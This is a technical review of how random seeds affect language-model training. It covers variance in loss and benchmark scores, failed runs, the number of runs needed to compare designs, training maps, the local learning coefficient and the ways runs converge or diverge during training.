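Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, were fairly stable. Other scores varied much more, by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The differences reached 9 points on FDA and 8 points on SWDE, two tasks that involve retrieving facts from a supplied text. Substantial variation remained when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and varied only the initial weights.

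Smaller models with nearly the same perplexity can also differ in accuracy. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight models of the GPT-2 small design (12 layers and an embedding size of 768), varying the initialisation and data order. The two with the lowest perplexity, 19.00 and 19.02, scored 26.7 and 24.8 per cent on LAMBADA. A third, with a perplexity of 19.09, scored highest of the eight, at 27.4 per cent.

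Benchmark accuracy varies more between seeds than loss does, partly because of how each is calculated. The loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and a small change in a probability changes it only slightly. Accuracy is the share of right answers on far fewer items, so if a model gives one option a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, a tiny change can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

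Jordan argued that in standard image classification nearly all the variation in test accuracy is of this harmless kind. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their lead was almost entirely luck with particular images.

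The explanation is that the runs made nearly independent errors. If a fraction ε_i of runs get item i wrong, and an error on one item says nothing about errors on others, then the variance of the error rate across runs is

(1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i), summed over the n test items.

For Jordan's longest runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on the whole population of images was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. The formula also shows how much language benchmark scores could vary by chance alone. Suppose every run gives the same result on 700 of a test's 1,000 questions and has an even chance of answering each of the other 300 correctly. The standard deviation is then 0.87 points, and the scores of eight equally good runs would typically span about 2.5 points.

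This argument has limits, some of which Jordan pointed out. After only four passes through the data, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points but the formula predicted 0.22, so some runs really were better than others. The same was true when training was unstable or the test data came from a different source than the training data. Many language models see most of their data only once, so they may be more like Jordan's short runs than the long ones.

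A fine-tuning study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation expected from a limited number of test questions. If errors were independent, the variation between runs could not exceed the sampling variation under Jordan's formula, because the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i) is never more than ε̄(1 − ε̄), where ε̄ is the average error rate. The excess must come from errors that rise and fall together across questions, which means some runs were better at the task than others.

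Sampling noise also probably doesn't explain the spread in loss. Kim and colleagues measured loss on 1,024 sequences containing about 4 million tokens. Even if the average loss on each sequence varied independently by 0.05 from run to run, the overall average would vary by only 0.0016, about a fifth of the 0.0082 they observed.

### Runs that fail

Only five of Oskin's eight runs trained successfully, reaching perplexities between 19.00 and 19.65. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, although the training recipe was ordinary. They also did worse on LAMBADA, scoring 15 to 21 per cent, so the difference in quality was real and did not depend on the choice of test set.

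Failures like these make the standard deviation a poor summary. The standard deviation in perplexity is 0.27 for the five successful runs and 7.1 for all eight, and the larger figure doesn't describe the spread within either the successful or the failed runs. Reporting the failure rate separately is more informative, but eight runs give only a rough estimate of it. With three failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. A smaller experiment could easily have missed the problem, since at a failure rate of three in eight, three runs would all succeed about a quarter of the time.

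One of three seeds also diverged in a 1.3-billion-parameter configuration in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, and van der Wal and colleagues found two outlier runs among the PolyPythias. Excluding failed runs can be reasonable if the exclusion rule doesn't depend on the result under study. Oskin excluded runs on quality alone, before measuring how interpretable they were. The failed models scored higher on a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal which inputs activate it, so including them would have made the design look more interpretable than it was.

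### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher trains n runs of each of two designs, and the results within each design have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80 per cent of the time. Solving for n gives

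n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)² runs per design.

With Abu Ayyash's standard deviation of 0.046, detecting a perplexity difference of 0.05 between two designs takes about 14 runs of each. A difference of 0.1 takes 4 runs of each, and 0.02 takes 85. Two runs of the same design would differ by more than 0.05 about 44 per cent of the time.

These numbers depend on the estimate of σ, which is uncertain because 0.046 comes from only five runs. Given its confidence interval, a difference of 0.05 could require anywhere from 5 to 112 runs per design. The formula also assumes that results cluster around one value, so it doesn't work for designs that sometimes fail or for toy tasks where the outcomes form two separate peaks.

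Three runs can be enough when the difference between designs is large compared with the variation between runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses three runs per design, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for each average extends 4.30 standard errors, or about 2.5 standard deviations, to either side. The proposed design still clearly beat all three alternatives, because its loss was lower by at least 0.015 and the runs of each design were close together.

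Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. The researcher trains both designs from the same seeds and averages the differences between paired runs, so any advantage that a seed gives to both designs cancels out. This takes about 16(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)² pairs, where ρ is the correlation between the two designs' results across seeds. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the 14 runs per design to 6, plus one or two because the formula gives slightly too few for small samples.

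The correlation between the losses of runs paired by seed is hard to know in advance. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives the loss for each seed of a 520-million-parameter model trained on data repeated 4, 8 or 16 times. Across the first six seeds, the losses for 8 and 16 repetitions have a correlation of 0.60, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 44 per cent. In a second set of six seeds, the correlation is 0.23 and pairing reduces the variance by 20 per cent. The correlation between the losses for 4 and 8 repetitions is only 0.04, so pairing barely reduces the variance.

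Pairing runs by seed can even appear to make a comparison noisier. Abu Ayyash compared two versions of the 123-million-parameter model, one with the residual stream divided into three groups and one with it left as a single group. With seed 42, the three-group version had the lower perplexity at all 30 checkpoints and finished 0.10 lower. With the other two seeds, the one-group version finished lower by 0.13 and 0.21. The average difference, 0.08 in favour of one group, was smaller than its standard error of 0.09. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with the 0.12 expected from unrelated runs, but three pairs are too few to show that the two versions' perplexities were negatively correlated across seeds.

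The 30 checkpoints were much weaker evidence than 30 independent measurements would be, because a run that is ahead at one checkpoint tends to be ahead at the next. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* used this dependence to remove much of the variation between seeds late in training. It subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each run's loss curve, then divided the result by its final value.

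Runs with the same seed can also start from different weights. Thomas points out that adding gradient clipping leaves the initial weights unchanged, but adding attention biases changes them because the program then draws its random numbers in a different order. Paired runs at d = 64 and d = 128 can share a data order, but they can't share a full set of initial weights because their weight matrices have different shapes.

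## Do runs from different seeds go through the same stages of learning?

Runs that finish with nearly the same loss may have learned different things along the way, or the same things in a different order. Finding out requires checkpoints from many runs. The PolyPythias include ten runs at each of five sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 until training ends at step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens and the last step after 300 billion.

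On most measures, runs of the same size go through similar stages at similar times. Their individual answers vary more, and two of the ten largest runs went badly wrong partway through training.

### Accuracy and agreement on answers

Van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy on eight benchmarks. Four were too hard for any model to score better than chance. On the other four, which cover school science, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage, most of the improvement came after step 1,000. All model sizes except the largest then lost some accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Apart from the two failed runs, the accuracy curves for different seeds stayed close together.

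Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to check whether the runs also gave the same answers. They compared each run's answers at a given step with those of the seed-0 run of the same size at that step, and with the run's own answers at the end of training. The table shows approximate kappa values for two sets of science questions.

| Step | Kappa with seed 0 at the same step | Kappa with the run's own final answers |
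| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 143,000 | 0.5 | 1 (by definition) |

At step 1,000, a run's answers are closer to another run's answers at the same step than to its own final answers. After step 10,000, each run gradually settles on its final answers, but the answers of different runs don't get any closer to each other.

Two runs with a kappa of 0.5 still disagree often. If each question has four options and the runs choose each option equally often, they give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. This is far more agreement than equal accuracy alone would produce. Two runs that each got a random half of the questions right, and guessed evenly among the wrong options on the rest, would agree on a third of the questions and have a kappa of 0.11.

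Accuracy had barely begun to rise at the early peak, so the agreement there probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models initially choose the same wrong answers. This could easily happen, because the model's answer on these benchmarks is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. A model that has learned little except which words are common will therefore tend to choose the option with the most common words, whatever the question. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it removes only the agreement expected if the runs chose independently.

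A gender bias also appeared at a similar time in different runs. Between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words such as "man" over female ones. Bias scores varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

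### From common words to longer phrases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely models follow simple word statistics as they train. They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the PolyPythias, on about 78,000 words in sentences that did not appear in the training data.

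Each word's log-probability under the model was compared with its n-gram log-probability, which comes from counting phrases in the training text. For n = 1, the n-gram probability is the word's frequency. For n = 3, it is the fraction of times that the previous two words were followed by this word, so "hand" has a high 3-gram probability after "the other". If the full phrase never occurs in the training text, the estimate uses a shorter phrase.

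The models' predictions correlated most strongly with word frequency first, then with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer phrases rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. To separate these overlapping influences, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log p(word) ≈ β₀ + β₁ log p₁(word) + β₅ log p₅(word) + β_s × similarity,

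where p₁ and p₅ are the 1-gram and 5-gram probabilities, and similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words in its context. In every model β₁ rose sharply at first, while β₅ stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. Then β₁ fell and β₅ rose, and finally both levelled off. When β₁ was at its peak, these three simple predictors explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. They explained less later, but after the first 128 steps or so they always explained at least half.

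Different seeds gave almost identical curves. The main exception was one outlying checkpoint late in a run of a 345-million-parameter model. The curves also had the same shape in models that aren't Transformers. Michaelov and colleagues trained a Transformer and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, from the same six seeds and on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models differed in both seed and architecture.

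This suggests that the order of learning depends mainly on the task of predicting text. A likely reason is that a model needs little data to learn how common a word is, but more to learn five-word phrases, because most of them are rare. The timing varied, however, with larger models going through the phases earlier than smaller ones in the Pythia family, which includes the PolyPythias, while the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later than the smaller.

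The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because correlation, unlike KL divergence, can miss a large difference in confidence between two models. The three architectures also trained on only about 2.1 billion tokens, as many as the PolyPythias had processed at step 1,000, when their answers agreed most. The experiment therefore can't show whether the architectures would have diverged later.

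### When linguistic information appears

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes on the PolyPythias' internal vectors to predict seven properties of text, including parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names and sentiment. Each probe's input was a weighted average of the vectors from all layers. Because a flexible probe can learn to assign correct labels even to random vectors, the training objective penalised complicated probes.

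The probes' scores began to improve at about step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. Larger models reached higher scores, but the curves had similar shapes at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any two curves that rise and then level off at about the same time will correlate strongly.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured how fast the representations were changing by computing the subspace angles between probes from consecutive checkpoints. The angles grew until about step 1,000, stayed large until about step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20 degrees by the end of training. This roughly follows the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The learning rate peaked at about step 2,000 and then declined, so the angles would likely shrink late in training even if there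 was still much to learn.

The angles compare successive checkpoints of one run, and the probe scores show only that each property is about equally easy to read from every run. Neither measurement compares one seed's vectors with another's, so together they support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the representations are similar across seeds.

### How to build a training map

A training map represents a run as a path through a small number of states. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size, their variance, and the mean and variance of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They then rescaled each statistic to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation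 of one.

The next step is to fit a hidden Markov model to these sequences from all the runs. This is a statistical model in which a run is always in one of a few unobserved states and may move to another at each checkpoint. Each state k has its own typical statistics μ_k and its own spread Σ_k. The probability of a sequence of states s and observed statistics z is

p(s, z) = p(s₁) N(z₁; μ_{s₁}, Σ_{s₁}) × Π_{t≥2} p(s_t | s_{t−1}) N(z_t; μ_{s_t}, Σ_{s_t}),

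where N is the normal distribution. The fitting procedure chooses the typical statistics, the spreads and the transition probabilities that make the observed statistics most likely. It then assigns a state to every checkpoint. The map has one node for each state and an arrow for each transition that at least one run made.

Hu and colleagues measured the share of time each run spent in each state of the map. They used these shares, called a "bag of states", in a linear regression to predict how long the run took to converge. They called a state a "detour" if some runs converged without visiting it and more time spent there was associated with slower convergence.

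Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer from 40 seeds to add numbers modulo 113, a task on which test accuracy can jump long after a model has memorised the training examples. All the runs started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3, but they went through different sequences of states to get there.

| Route | First transition made by | Average epoch of convergence | Fall in weight norm at the first transition (standard deviations) |
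| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 3 | 2 runs | 1,810 | 1.68 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 34 runs | 2,950 | 0.59 |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 4 runs | 5,450 | 2.08 |

The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, fell moderately just after memorisation in the fastest runs. It fell either less or more in slower runs. This is only a correlation, and just two runs took the fastest route.

Changing a model can alter how much its route through training depends on the seed, even when the task stays the same. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed the same route. When Hu and colleagues removed two features that stabilise its training, batch normalisation and residual connections, the route forked, and runs on the slower branch took about twice as long to converge on average. Conversely, adding normalisation layers and other stabilising changes to the models that had learned late made them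 less sensitive to the seed.

However, a training map isn't strong evidence that learning happens in distinct stages, because a hidden Markov model with five states would divide a run into segments even if the weights grew smoothly throughout training. The method is more useful for showing that two runs took different routes.

### The two outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues built a map with five states, numbered 0 to 4, for each size of PolyPythia. 48 of the 50 runs went through the states in order, without returning to an earlier one. The table shows the average training step of each transition, with the standard deviation in brackets. The figures for 410 million parameters exclude the two outliers.

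| Parameters | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 5,000 (700) | 38,000 (3,500) | 72,000 (2,200) | 108,000 (2,700) |
| 31 million | 7,000 (700) | 42,000 (2,600) | 69,000 (2,100) | 104,000 (2,000) |
| 70 million | 6,000 (600) | 28,000 (3,100) | 58,000 (3,300) | 94,000 (2,500) |
| 160 million | 2,000 (0) | 18,000 (800) | 61,000 (1,500) | 100,000 (1,600) |
| 410 million | 18,000 (22,600) | 35,000 (24,100) | 73,000 (20,900) | 114,000 (4,900) |

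These figures don't match the paper's written summary, which places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000. On average, both transitions came well after step 10,000 at every size, so they don't coincide with the period when the probe scores rose fastest.

At the four smaller sizes, runs changed state at similar times. At 410 million parameters, the timing of the first three transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps between seeds, even without the outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain this. Since the eight remaining runs had similar accuracy, it seems the statistics of the weights can change at quite different times without much effect on performance.

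Seeds 3 and 4 were the two outliers. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. On the map, they entered state 2 early and never made the usual transition to state 3. They jumped to state 4 instead, as the variance of the singular values rose. That variance then fell sharply as the runs returned to earlier states, and their accuracy dropped at the same time. The two runs left the usual path on the map long before their benchmark scores fell.

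A regression on the bag of states explained 99 per cent of the variance in final accuracy at 410 million parameters, but this figure depends heavily on one run. The paper lists what it calls a regression coefficient for each seed. These values are more likely to be predicted scores, because a regression on five states can't have ten such coefficients and the values average zero, as standardised scores should. Seed 4 has a value of −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57 and the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49, so seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation.

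At the smaller sizes, the regression explained between 3 and 75 per cent of the variance. With ten runs and five shares that must add up to one, a regression on noise would explain 44 per cent on average, and even 75 per cent isn't statistically significant. The maps therefore seem to identify failed runs but are little help in predicting which healthy run will do best.

Hidden Markov models fitted to smaller models could also identify the failures. When van der Wal and colleagues used those fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs to assign states to the largest models, the regressions still explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in final accuracy. With the hidden Markov model from the 14-million-parameter runs, the regression explained only 18 per cent. All of these predictions used the whole run. Predictions from partial runs became reliable after about 120,000 of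 the 143,000 steps, when stopping would save at most a sixth of the computation.

### The local learning coefficient

Another way to look for stages in the weights is to measure how many directions of change matter to the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) does this by asking how quickly the region of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly" becomes stricter. Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss ℓ, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ℓ(w*) + ε. As ε approaches zero,

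V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number that is often 1, and λ is the LLC.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight, the interval doesn't shrink as ε decreases, and λ is 0. In simple cases like these, the contributions of separate weights add up, so a model whose loss is the sum of the squares of its d weights has an LLC of d/2. A lower LLC means that more of the weights can change with little effect on the loss, and researchers often interpret it as a sign of a simpler solution.

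The reason to expect stages comes from a result in Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, the solution that the data favour is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ log n.

The second term penalises complexity, but it grows more slowly with n than the first. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another and an LLC 10 higher. Bayesian inference favours the simpler solution when n is small, and the more accurate one once n passes about 9,100 examples. Training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy.

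Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages. They estimated it by taking many small, noisy steps around a checkpoint's weights, with a pull back towards the starting point, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They then smoothed the estimates and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the definition of "level". In theory, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in training usually isn't at one, but the estimates were stable throughout training.

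### Stages in a three-million-parameter language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied this method to a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They found five stages and then looked for changes in the model that coincided with them.

| Steps | What the model learned | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) | Predictions came close to the actual bigram frequencies |
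| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens | Loss on these phrases improved relative to other text, and removing position information began to raise the loss |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token | Two first-layer heads increasingly did so |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and predictions late in a text improved relative to early ones |
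| After 17,000 | No significant change found | |

The first two stages match the order that Michaelov and colleagues later found in much larger models. The last two behaviours to be learned make up the induction circuit. The heads in this circuit had begun to connect during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

The LLC fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler as it began to build the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues can't fully explain this. In the Bayesian example above, the LLC rises as the loss falls, although a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower nℓ + λ log n.

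The training was repeated with five seeds, which varied both the initial weights and the data order. The first four stages appeared in every run, but the last stage split in two in three of the five. The late estimates were noisy, so the split may not mean much. A 50,000-parameter Transformer that learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input was more consistent, going through the same five stages in all five runs. It first predicted zero regardless of the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

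The comparison across seeds relies on the loss and LLC curves. The detailed descriptions of what the model learned in each stage come from a single run of each design. The other runs probably learned bigrams, phrases and induction in the same order, but similar LLC curves don't prove it.

### How attention heads divide the work of sorting

In a model that sorts lists, we can see how the heads' roles change during these stages. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer, attention-only model with two heads and an embedding size of 96. Its input was a list of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, followed by a separator, and it had to write out the same numbers in order. If the list contains 8, 3 and 5 and the model has just written 3, a head attends most strongly to 5, the smallest number in the list above 3, and copies it to the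 output.

The model learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, with both heads copying partly overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain ranges. As they did, the loss on lists like the training data fell further, and so did the LLC.

Urdshals and Urdshals interpret this division of labour as a simpler solution than overlapping heads. Weight decay, a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero, could have caused the simplification, but the division also appeared without it, though less cleanly. The LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head, so dividing the numbers between heads can't be the only reason for the decline.

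The training data strongly affected the heads' final roles. In lists drawn at random, neighbouring numbers in sorted order differ by about 4.7 on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals favoured lists with smaller gaps, averaging 2.2, the heads again divided the numbers at first, but one head's share shrank until that head switched to copy suppression, in which it attended to the same numbers as the other head and slightly lowered their scores in the output. Replacing this head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly, so the other head was doing nearly all the sorting.

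The size of the gaps also helps explain how finely the heads divide the numbers. Suppose the model has just written 10, and the next numbers are 12 and 15. If a head's attention score falls by g for each step up the number line, 12 scores 3g higher than 15. When the gaps are smaller, g has to be larger to keep the same margin. A head can maintain a steep slope more easily over a short range of numbers. In the trained models, g multiplied by the average gap stayed roughly constant across a wide range of gaps, and smaller gaps went with shorter ranges.

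At a similar average gap, data with the least varied gaps led to one head doing almost everything, more varied gaps led to copy suppression, and the most varied gaps led to the heads dividing the numbers between them. The change to copy suppression seemed hard to reverse. Further training on small-gap lists turned a model with divided heads into one with copy suppression, but further training on ordinary lists didn't turn it back.

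Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline model from only three seeds. All three models divided the numbers between their heads, and the number of separate ranges differed by at most one. Urdshals and Urdshals did not systematically test whether the seed matters for the other datasets, where a small difference between runs might determine whether a model divides the numbers between its heads or learns copy suppression.

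## Do runs grow more alike as training goes on?

Two runs can go through the same stages at the same time and still make different predictions about the next word. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how this difference changes during training, using five of the ten PolyPythia seeds (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) at each of the five model sizes. The runs' predictions become more similar early in training, diverge sharply while the models are still improving, and then slowly become more similar again, but only in the larger models.

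Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between runs of the same size, averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They did this at 19 checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000, with the step number roughly doubling each time.

### Four phases

| Phase | Steps | Tokens processed by the end | Agreement between runs | What the models are learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0–16 | 34 million | Flat | Very little |
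| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | 540 million | Rises quickly | How common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | 4.2 billion | Falls quickly | To use the preceding words |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000–128,000 | 268 billion | Rises slowly in larger models, stays roughly flat in the smallest | To use more distant text |

Untrained models assign slightly different probabilities to tokens at random, so the divergence between them starts above zero. Suppose each run's score for each token includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each run's loss would be about 0.13 higher than that of a model that gives every token the same probability, but the divergence between two such runs would be 0.25. Agreement barely changes during the first 16 steps, probably because the learning rate is still very small.

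The models then learn word frequencies, which are nearly the same for every run because they are a property of the training text. By step 256, a token that appears once in every 100,000 tokens on average has occurred about 5,400 times, so an estimate of its frequency would typically be off by only 1.4 per cent. The models still make little use of context at this point, and agreement between runs varies little across contexts.

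In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with 124 million parameters from different seeds and generated continuations of 100 passages. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". The models generally wrote coherent sentences by step 10,000.

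Agreement between runs falls once the models start using context, probably because there are far more contexts than tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion two-token contexts, most of which rarely or never occur in the training text. A model's predictions in these contexts depend on how it generalises from similar ones, which could easily vary with the initial weights and the data order.

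Chang and colleagues had already found a similar rise, fall and recovery by correlating their runs' surprisals on a million tokens. The correlation peaked almost exactly when the models' predictions were closest to word frequencies. It then fell until the predictions approached 5-gram probabilities, and rose steadily for the rest of training. The correlation stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000, so the dip was small, but correlation can miss differences in confidence.

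### How models can improve while moving apart

The loss of the Pythia models fell throughout training, including the phase when the runs were diverging. A model's expected loss is its KL divergence from the true probabilities plus a constant, so the models were getting closer to the true probabilities even as they grew less alike.

A small example shows why runs need not grow more alike as training goes on. Suppose the true probabilities of "sat", "ran" and "slept" in some context are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The table gives divergences in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

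| Stage | Model A | Model B | Divergence of each model from the truth | Divergence between the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Middle | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.6, 0.05, 0.35) | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Late | (0.75, 0.15, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Between the early and middle stages, both models raise the probability they give "sat". But A still gives far too much probability to "ran", and B to "slept". Each model's divergence from the truth is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.35) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.17, about half its earlier value. The divergence between them is 0.35 ln(0.35/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35), or 0.58, because they now make opposite errors.

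Averaging their predictions gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is only 0.09 from the truth. This is why Kim and colleagues could lower the loss by combining runs that were about equally good. In the late stage, both models are so close to the truth that they are also close to each other. Two models can move apart while improving only if both still have sizeable errors.

### Why the smallest models don't reconverge

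In the smallest models, agreement mostly levels off after about step 2,000, and the runs end training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities. A small model may never get past the middle stage of the example in many contexts. It can't represent everything in the training text, and different runs may make their errors in different places.

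Michaelov and colleagues found that small models' predictions stay closer to word frequencies and short phrases than large models' do, perhaps because of limited capacity. Runs agree most when they predict from word frequencies, so this alone should make small models more alike. Limited capacity can explain disagreement between small models only if their remaining errors also differ between runs, which nobody has shown directly.

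The embedding size may be one source of such errors. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the late drop in small models' accuracy to "saturation", a mismatch between the short vectors inside the model and the large output matrix that turns them into scores for every token. With vectors of 512 numbers and about 50,000 tokens, a model may be unable to represent all the differences between contexts, and two runs could each miss different ones. This could plausibly explain the disagreement, but Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test it.

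The model sizes also differ in learning rate as well as capacity. In *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers, an embedding size of 512 and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, an embedding size of 1,024 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. A higher learning rate makes the weights fluctuate more, which could by itself keep runs of a small model from growing more alike. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest sizes share a learning rate and still differ in how well their runs agree.

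The five runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, include seed 3, one of the two outliers with spikes in training loss. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs, so it probably lowers the measured agreement. Runs of this size without such spikes may therefore reconverge more than the published curve shows.

### Frequent words, rare words and parts of speech

Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped the 4,662 positions by the token that actually came next. Agreement held up fairly well during the sharp-divergence phase where that token was frequent, but where it was rare, agreement fell steeply and ended lower than before training.

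The KL divergence at a position compares the two runs' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the token that came next. The results therefore show that runs disagree more in contexts that happen to precede a rare word. Such contexts often allow many continuations, while frequent words such as "of" often follow contexts that allow few.

Runs also agreed more when the next word was a function word, such as a determiner, pronoun, preposition or modal verb like "can", than when it was a noun, adjective or other verb. In the 410-million-parameter models, agreement before nouns ended no higher than it started. The results were better for verbs, especially base forms and the past tense, but worse for participles such as "taken".

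Function words are very common, so their advantage could be an effect of frequency. Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both factors and report that it supports their main results, but they give coefficients only for frequency and model size. Chang and colleagues' evidence suggests that frequency is the better explanation. In their models, a token's frequency explained 19.5 per cent of the variance in how much its learning curve differed between runs, while part of speech added only 2.6 percentage points after the other predictors. After accounting for those predictors, they found that function words tended to be more variable than average. They measured variability over the whole learning curve rather than agreement at one checkpoint, so this doesn't directly contradict Fehlauer and colleagues, but it is a reason not to treat grammatical category as the cause.

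Runs also agreed strongly before tokens that the trained model found very easy to predict, but agreement was similar for tokens with a final surprisal of 1 bit and those with more than 8. Many of the positions with the least disagreement come before the end of a word, such as "ptions" (0.013) or "ied" (0.039), where the earlier letters nearly determine the rest. But the position with the most disagreement in the published list also comes before a word fragment, "LEY" (2.87).

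The small sample matters most for these comparisons. If the divergence varies across positions with a standard deviation of 0.4, its average has a standard error of only 0.006 over all 4,662 positions, but 0.06 over a category of 50 tokens. Both figures assume independent positions, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and the whole sample is only a little longer than two of the models' training sequences. The overall rise and fall is better supported because Chang and colleagues also found it, on far more text. Finer distinctions, such as those between verb forms, need a larger sample.

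### Warm-up and induction heads

The timing of the phases may partly reflect the learning-rate schedule. The first three phases fall within warm-up, when the Pythia learning rate rises to its peak, and reconvergence begins roughly when warm-up ends. If the rise is linear, the learning rate is under 1 per cent of its peak at step 16 and about 13 per cent at step 256. Larger updates could push runs apart during warm-up, and the runs could then settle as the updates shrink.

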